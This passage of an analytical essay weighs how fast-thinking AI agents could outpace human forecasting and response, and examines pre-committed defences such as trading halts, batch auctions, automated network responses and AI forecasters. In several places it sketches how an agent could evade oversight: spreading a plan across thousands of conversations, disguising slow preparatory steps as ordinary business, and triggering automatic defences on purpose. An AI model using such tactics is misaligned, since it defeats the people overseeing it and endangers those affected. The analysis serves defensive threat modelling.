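The first formula treats the waiting time as fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast mind could greatly shorten it. They concede that a civilisation thinking a thousand times faster than humanity wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since even brilliant minds must sometimes wait for experimental results. But they argue that thought can replace many experiments. An agent might realise that existing data already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or run many crude tests at once. It might skip the test and build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. It could also speed up laboratory work, for instance by ordering one bacterium with the genetic code to make ten drugs instead of ordering each drug separately.

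Speed makes it worthwhile to replace waiting with thought more often. At *k* = 1,000, an extra 1,000 hours of thought takes the system one hour, so it is worthwhile if it saves more than one hour of waiting, while for a person it would have to save more than 1,000. In the example with 100 hours of waiting, if another 9,000 hours of thought cut the waiting to 20 hours, the system would finish after 30 hours instead of 101.

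How often people or machines can make that trade is an empirical question, and some of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples support it better than others. They point out that the Human Genome Project, which was expected to take fifteen years, finished two years early, and that scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. If "most" means at least half, the pace in those two years was more than five times the average of the previous eleven. But it took eleven years to reach that pace, and the whole project took only 13% less time than planned.

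Einstein's general theory of relativity is better evidence. Astronomers first tested it on new data during a solar eclipse in 1919, more than three years after Einstein completed it, but careful thinkers had good reason to accept it earlier because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory didn't. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested the theory in under a day with clocks on satellites, but it would have had to build the rockets first.

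#### The case that the world is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) take almost the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each happen at their own pace. They also consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their account in four steps: researchers invent a method, developers turn it into a product, people adopt it, and organisations and laws change to make use of it. The later steps depend on the earlier ones, and experience from real use informs further research.

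In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which happens only as fast as people adopt it. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades, and factories, which had to reorganise to benefit from electricity. By his figures, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

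In *Could AI slow science?*, published in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to research. Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by the measures Narayanan and Kapoor consider, progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare trying to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

#### What scientists report

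Surveys of scientists show that part of this is already happening. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before.

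The first formula predicts growing backlogs when thinking gets faster but waiting doesn't. Checking the AI's output also uses up some of the time saved. Of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. The survey relied on people's own impressions, and recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users.

Scientists don't seem to think these bottlenecks will stop progress. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) surveyed academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had chosen to use the product, so their optimism isn't surprising.

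Better designs can reduce the number of experiments needed, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Specialists have typically needed weeks or months per target. Between 22 and 35% of Claude's individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%, so each success took three to five designs instead of seven to ten. But if a laboratory tests all of its designs at once, halving their number saves money but doesn't shorten the wait. The higher success rate also comes from better designs, so it isn't evidence about speed alone.

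Economists see a similar limit in the wider economy. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports an estimate from early 2026 that AI could add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points to annual US productivity growth. Allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up lowers the estimate to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. The estimate uses data on models from 2025. As models get faster, the tasks that don't speed up will take a growing share of the remaining time.

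#### Different plans wait for different things

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mostly have different plans in mind. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about technologies spreading through an economy, which requires millions of people to change how they work, whereas a single agent's plan might need nobody's cooperation. Slammer spread in ten minutes because companies had spent years installing the software it attacked. A fast agent can likewise use technologies that are already widespread, including payment systems, delivery services and laboratories that take orders online.

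Some delays are also deliberate. Companies test drugs and driverless cars for years partly to avoid hurting anyone. An agent that didn't mind causing harm could skip those tests, so the time responsible companies take is a poor guide to how long the agent would need.

Yudkowsky and Soares have the better argument that waiting time isn't fixed, since people already shorten it when they have a reason to. But they haven't shown that more thought could reduce most of it to almost nothing. Cells need time to grow, and an agent that wants to know how a particular person will react may have to ask them. The first formula is therefore safest when *W* is the shortest wait a determined agent could arrange, which may be much shorter than people are used to.

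### Which domains are most exposed?

The three conditions give very different results in different kinds of work. The table gives rough judgements for a system at *k* = 1,000.

| Domain | Waiting | Moves between checks | Can people undo the result? | Main effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Seconds to minutes per step | Hundreds or more | Not if data have leaked | Route becomes effectively unforeseeable |
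| Markets | Fractions of a second per trade | Thousands | Partly | Trades become unanswerable in time |
| Persuasion | Minutes to months | Few in one conversation | Depends on what the person has done | Better-prepared arguments |
| Laboratory work | Hours to months per experiment | Few | Usually, until something leaves the laboratory | More ideas than anyone can test |
| Manufacturing | Weeks to years | Few | Usually, at a cost | Better designs, little change in timing |

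Software is the most exposed because an agent can think, act and see the result entirely on a computer. Research on software has the same advantage. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes a system from Sakana AI that goes from an idea to a draft paper and a simulated review, and currently focuses on machine learning because it can run those experiments entirely in software. Mathematics involves even less waiting. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first, partly because programs such as Lean can check proofs automatically.

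The Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz has compared Claude to a strong graduate student working at 20 times the speed, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce results that Schwartz had spent weeks coding. If he spent two 40-hour weeks, the speed ratio *k* was about 240 on that task, though reproducing a known result is easier than getting it the first time.

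Whole research programmes have sped up far less. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If *k* were 20 for the thinking involved, a doubling would mean that nearly half of the original time was spent on things that didn't speed up, likely including training runs and human decisions. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks.

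Markets look similar to software on the first two conditions, but today's fastest trading strategies are simple enough for people to forecast, and exchanges can sometimes cancel the trades. An agent that used its speed to think up new strategies would be harder to forecast, so markets could become more like software.

A conversation can move only as fast as the listener responds. But when someone takes two minutes to answer a message, an agent at *k* = 1,000 has the equivalent of about 33 hours to plan the next one. The agent could also hold thousands of conversations at once, and a supervisor who reads a few of them might not see that they belong to the same plan. The slow pace helps only if somebody recognises what is happening. Once a person has given away a password, the rest of the plan can continue at software speed.

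*Scaling Science* (2026) notes that laboratory researchers must wait for samples, instruments, reactions and cell cultures. Robots can remove some of this waiting, but the Stanford researcher James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are still mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Manufacturing also requires heavy materials and expensive machines. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, Körding and Marinescu compare the limit to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter would miss balls that were out of reach or too fast. In their view, intelligence and physical work depend on each other, so adding more of only one helps less and less.

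A plan's domain depends on its steps rather than its target. Building a factory takes years of deliveries and construction that anyone can watch, but sabotaging an existing factory's control system is a software plan and might take minutes.

Many plans also combine domains, and an agent that needs a physical product has to wait for it, however quickly it does everything else. That wait may be people's best chance to notice the plan, if it comes before the harm. An agent that understood this could rent a building, order equipment, and finish the other slow steps first, while they still looked like ordinary business. Only the fast steps would then be left when its purpose became clear.

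## Can people make up for slow reactions by deciding in advance?

If people choose a response beforehand and let a machine carry it out, they don't have to act when the plan arrives. In the condition *F* + *R* < *T*, this cuts the response time *R* from days to a fraction of a second. It also shortens the forecasting time *F* if the machine can detect the plan by itself.

Somebody has to foresee what the machine should react to, but the description can be quite general. A filter for one worm's message stops only that worm, while a rule that halts trading when share prices fall by 7% applies whatever made them fall. So foreseeing the kind of plan, or just the kind of damage, is useful even when a forecast of the particular plan would come too late.

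### Pausing the market

After the 2010 crash, US regulators approved new price limits for single shares and stricter halts for the whole market. The Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If offers stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

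Trading stops across the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops for the rest of the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the history of these limits. The previous rule required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, so it did not halt trading in the 2010 crash, when the index dropped about 9%.

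The new rule stopped the market four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the exchanges automatically stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds. CME, which runs the E-mini market, stopped its contracts by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. The call had started before the index reached the limit, but stopping the contracts still took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 of them in that time.

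The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices swung less soon after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The exchanges' trade association, the WFE, found that returns became steadier. But both groups represent the businesses that run the halts, and prices might have settled anyway. The economist Hui Chen, quoted in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

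Halts may also encourage the selling they are supposed to prevent. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who know they can't sell during a halt. As the market nears the limit, some of them sell early, which pushes prices down and makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020 fits the model, since volatility rose faster and faster as the market approached the limit. But falling markets tend to be volatile anyway, so the limit may not explain all of the increase.

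The Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% limit, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% limit. The WFE found that traders held back just before the halts. However, a few days of trading can't rule out a weak effect, and a badly chosen limit can cause trouble. China introduced halts with a 5% limit in January 2016, and they stopped the market on two of the first four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. China soon abandoned them. Chen advises setting wider limits in markets that normally move more.

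#### A better test of pauses

The effect of a trading pause is hard to measure because exchanges pause trading only when prices are already moving sharply. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, addressed this problem by using the Tokyo Stock Exchange's price limits, which are set in yen. A 30-yen limit is 3% of the price of a 1,000-yen share but 2% of the price of a 1,500-yen share. The same percentage move can pause trading in one share and not the other, for reasons unrelated to the news.

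The study covered the 500 most valuable companies on the exchange from 2014 to early 2021. Pauses made prices less volatile afterwards and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, because traders could see the imbalance during the pause and sent orders on the other side. On 13 March 2020, for example, sell orders would have opened Toyota at 5,850 yen. The exchange delayed the opening for nine minutes, buyers came in, and trading started at 5,926.

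The benefits were smaller for volatile shares that had recently fallen, especially when the whole market was falling, which is when people most want a pause to work. American results are mixed. In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found fewer large price reversals with the bands than before single shares had any limits. But a 2019 study of Nasdaq by Hautsch and Horvath, which Kasahara and Yamada discuss, found that volatility rose after a pause. That study compared periods before and after the rule began, so other changes may have affected the result.

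#### When the limits are wrong

A fixed limit can become outdated. In January 1997, US exchanges set their first trading halt to trigger when the Dow Jones fell 350 points, then about 5.4%. By October the index had risen so much that 350 points was only 4.5%, a fall that had occurred on 11 earlier days since 1945. The market hit the limit on 27 October, reopened, fell further and closed early. The exchanges later switched to limits based on percentages.

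Korea has used its brakes far more often. Its "sidecar" rule suspends some orders from trading programs for five minutes after a sharp move in futures. The Korea Times' *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (2026) reports 72 uses by 30 July. On two days that week, prices kept falling after the sidecar until trading stopped across the whole market. At 9:03 on 6 November, the main market halted for 20 minutes, after falling more than 8%. At 10:15 it was still down 7.7%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean market hit by 'Black Friday' as Kospi plunges below 5,000* (2026). Investors were reacting to real news about American technology companies, which a pause couldn't change.

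Limits can also stop trading when little is wrong. When Korea opened an evening market in September 2026, a separate safeguard for single shares paused trading 1,637 times in four hours. Korea JoongAng Daily's *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut* attributes this to thin trading, where even a small order can move a price a long way. On average, prices moved less that evening than during the day.

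These pauses give people time to think, but they would give a fast mind much more. During a 15-minute halt, a system at *k* = 1,000 has 250 hours to think. The halt stops the system from trading, which helps people if its plan depends on acting before anyone can respond, but it also helps the system if it needs time to find a better plan.

### Delaying orders and trading in batches

Exchanges can also reduce the value of speed while trading continues. In autumn 2016, as Johnson describes, the US exchange IEX began sending orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay is 35 to 70 times the usual winning margin in London's trading races, but about one seven-hundredth of a person's reaction time.

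If every order went through the coil, the fastest trader would still arrive first. The delay works because IEX can adjust some of the offers waiting on its exchange without sending the changes through the coil. When the price changes elsewhere, IEX can update those offers before a fast trader's order arrives to take them at the old price.

Individual investors would hardly notice the wait, but the effect on the whole market is less clear. Johnson warned in 2017 that policymakers had no scientific understanding of that effect. Programs can misread information that arrives late, as may have happened in the Suncor case. Johnson also suggested that carefully chosen delays might make markets more stable.

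In 2015 Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed a bigger change, frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry them all out at the single price where supply matches demand. In continuous trading, a firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster than its rival wins every race. With batches, its lead matters only if news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second of an interval, when it can still get an order in and the rival can't. For intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens once in 10,000 times.

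Firms whose orders arrive in the same batch have to compete on price. In the earlier sniping example, a market maker was still offering a share at £10.01 after news had made it worth £10.05. In a batch, several firms would bid the price up to nearly £10.05, so most of the four pence would go to the market maker instead of the fastest firm.

Traders would wait half an interval on average, a twentieth of a second. The practical difficulty is that shares trade in dozens of places, so if only one exchange used batches, its last price would become outdated between auctions. The case for the proposal therefore rests mainly on theory and on estimates, such as Aquilina and colleagues' estimate that trading would be 17% cheaper without races. Kasahara and Yamada also mention a 1992 model by Madhavan, in which batch auctions keep working in conditions where continuous trading breaks down. Exchanges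 already use single-price auctions to restart trading after a halt.

Neither measure would let people react as fast as the programs. A person who needs a quarter of a second to react would miss the batch that the programs get into. An exchange could make the intervals longer, but that would also give a fast mind more time to think before each auction.

### Automatic network defence and faster repair

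Network defenders need automatic responses even more than exchanges do. In the worm simulations, a response had to start within minutes, and the agent that attacked DIVD could take over an administrator's session in 1.3 seconds. A machine can block a message, lock an account or disconnect a computer that quickly, but it will sometimes do so when there is no attack.

False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are rare compared with ordinary activity. Suppose a network handles a million events a day and ten of them belong to an attack. A detector that catches 99% of attack events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will raise about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. About 1% of its alarms are therefore real, even though it classifies 99.9% of events correctly.

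Whether the machine should act on an alarm depends on what a mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *L* the damage that an immediate response prevents, and *C* the cost of responding to nothing. As a rough rule, an automatic response is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *p* is 1%, the prevented damage has to be at least 99 times the damage from a false alarm. Locking one account for ten minutes could easily meet that condition, but disconnecting a hospital's network probably couldn't, so the defender would need a better detector or a person to check first.

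An attacker can also set off a preset response on purpose. If a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the user names can lock everybody out. A fast agent could try many different triggers until it found one whose response harmed the victim more than a break-in would.

Fixing a flaw before an attack doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but the fix has to come soon enough. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA set federal agencies a default deadline of two weeks to fix newly discovered flaws on its list of flaws under attack. Verizon's 2026 figure for the median repair time, 43 days, is about three times as long. Even two weeks is slow, because attackers in CrowdStrike's data mostly strike within 48 hours of a published demonstration.

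Installing every fix automatically would save most of that time, but a fix can itself do damage. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but many of the crashed computers couldn't restart properly to receive the correction. Technicians had to repair them by hand, and airlines and hospitals had problems for days.

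A company can limit this risk by sending an update to 1% of machines first and waiting an hour for problems. The other 99% remain exposed for that hour, which matters little if the alternative is a delay of weeks but matters a lot if an attack is already spreading. Dividing a network into separate parts, as DIVD had, avoids this choice because the barriers work without an alarm or an update, though they make everyday work less convenient.

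### Could fast AI forecasters help?

People could also hand the forecasting to a system that thinks as fast as the agent they are worried about. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically tied with superforecasters, the best participants from Tetlock's research. ForecastBench includes questions about economic data, conflicts and elections.

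In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a four-month forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* says that a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, while one from the company FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A forecaster who works with another AI company writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of research in half an hour. Assuming a 40-hour week, that is 80 times as fast.

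The comparison with superforecasters isn't quite fair. Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that ForecastBench last collected the superforecasters' predictions two years earlier, on entirely different questions. Hatch runs a company that sells human forecasts, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Some questions also come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. *The copier line*, a forum analysis from August 2026, found that no entrant was reliably more accurate than that price. A forecaster predicting a hidden plan would have no such price to start from.

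Even so, a ten-minute forecast could make a large difference. In the earlier example at *k* = 100, the plan finished after 20 hours, but people needed 50 hours to forecast it. With an AI's forecast after ten minutes, they could foresee the plan before it finished. They would still need three days to respond, so they could stop it only if they also had a response ready.

#### Acting on a forecast that nobody can check

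If people won't have time to check a forecast, they can test the forecaster beforehand by scoring it on thousands of past questions and seeing whether the events it rated at 90% happened nine times out of ten. Then they can decide in advance what should happen at each level of probability, using the same rule as for alarms. If the forecaster is reliable, they don't need to follow its reasoning when the forecast arrives.

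Forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions, such as oil prices, may not be as good at predicting an agent's plans, because an agent that knows what they expect can choose something else. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists other weak points. For example, human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Prize Problems that year.

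Somebody choosing a response also needs conditional forecasts, such as what the agent will do next if they block a particular account. About a year before the article, AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing them with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

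AI forecasters may therefore be most useful before an attack. They can go through thousands of possible attacks while people still have weeks to decide which ones need a prepared response. Forecasts can't settle which losses people would accept or what they would be willing to shut down, so people have to decide those things too.

### Flash wars

Automatic responses are most dangerous when both opponents have them. Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None* warns that automated forces could start a "flash war", in which each side's machines react to the other's before any leader has chosen to fight. Two countries at war have no outside authority that can pause the fighting the way an exchange can pause trading in a falling market.

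White (2026), a strategist at the US Army War College, thinks armies are already moving in this direction. American officers learn the "OODA loop" of the Air Force strategist John Boyd: observe, orient, decide, act. White argues that the race for speed is reducing it to "predict-act", in which a machine acts as soon as its confidence passes a level that a person set beforehand. Commanders gain time but lose the chance to notice that they have misunderstood the situation. A faulty sensor or a deception could make one side strike first and set off the other side's automatic response.

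White cites the 2010 crash as an example and blames it on competing high-frequency programs, although the official account gives a larger role to one fund's selling program. The crash is reasonable evidence that combining automatic rules can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that speed alone causes escalation.

War games provide some evidence on that point. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in strategy scenarios. The experiments suggested that AI agents might make dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk could get drawn into a spiral towards conflict. Mazarr worries that leaders would become onlookers, afraid to take back control from systems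 moving faster than they could. He calls the evidence anecdotal because there were few scenarios and models. Neither exercise can show how often real governments would let this happen.

Human judgement can prevent mistakes that following a fixed rule would cause. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five, and he correctly reported a false alarm. A rule to launch missiles whenever the system reported an attack with high confidence would have started a nuclear war.

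#### Choosing safer automatic responses

The same reasoning doesn't rule out every automatic weapon. Ships' Phalanx guns and Israel's Iron Dome can shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a person may have only seconds to react. Waiting for a group to discuss a real attack may get people killed, while firing at a false alarm usually just wastes ammunition, although it can also hit a friendly aircraft. So in the rule for alarms, *L* is high and *C* is usually fairly low. For a nuclear launch, *C* is so large that hardly any level of confidence would be enough.

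White draws a similar distinction. He would let machines act on less certainty in fast defensive fighting and require near-certainty in an unclear crisis. He also wants machines to respond to uncertainty by automatically taking a defensive posture or standing by. Commanders would set these limits before the fighting starts and have teams try to fool their own systems.

One reader replied that such safeguards check only the machine's output. In Boyd's full model, people orient continuously, which includes giving up a picture of the situation that no longer fits. The reader suggested fixed points at which people stop and ask what evidence would change their assessment, with longer pauses when more is at stake, but this works only if they can wait without losing.

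Countries can make waiting safer. A government that fears losing its missiles in a first strike has a reason to launch them within minutes of a warning. If some of its missiles are on submarines that an enemy can't find, it can wait, investigate the warning and still respond the next day. Deciding in advance to buy submarines lengthens *T*, the time before the harm becomes irreversible, whereas writing a faster launch rule would shorten *R*.
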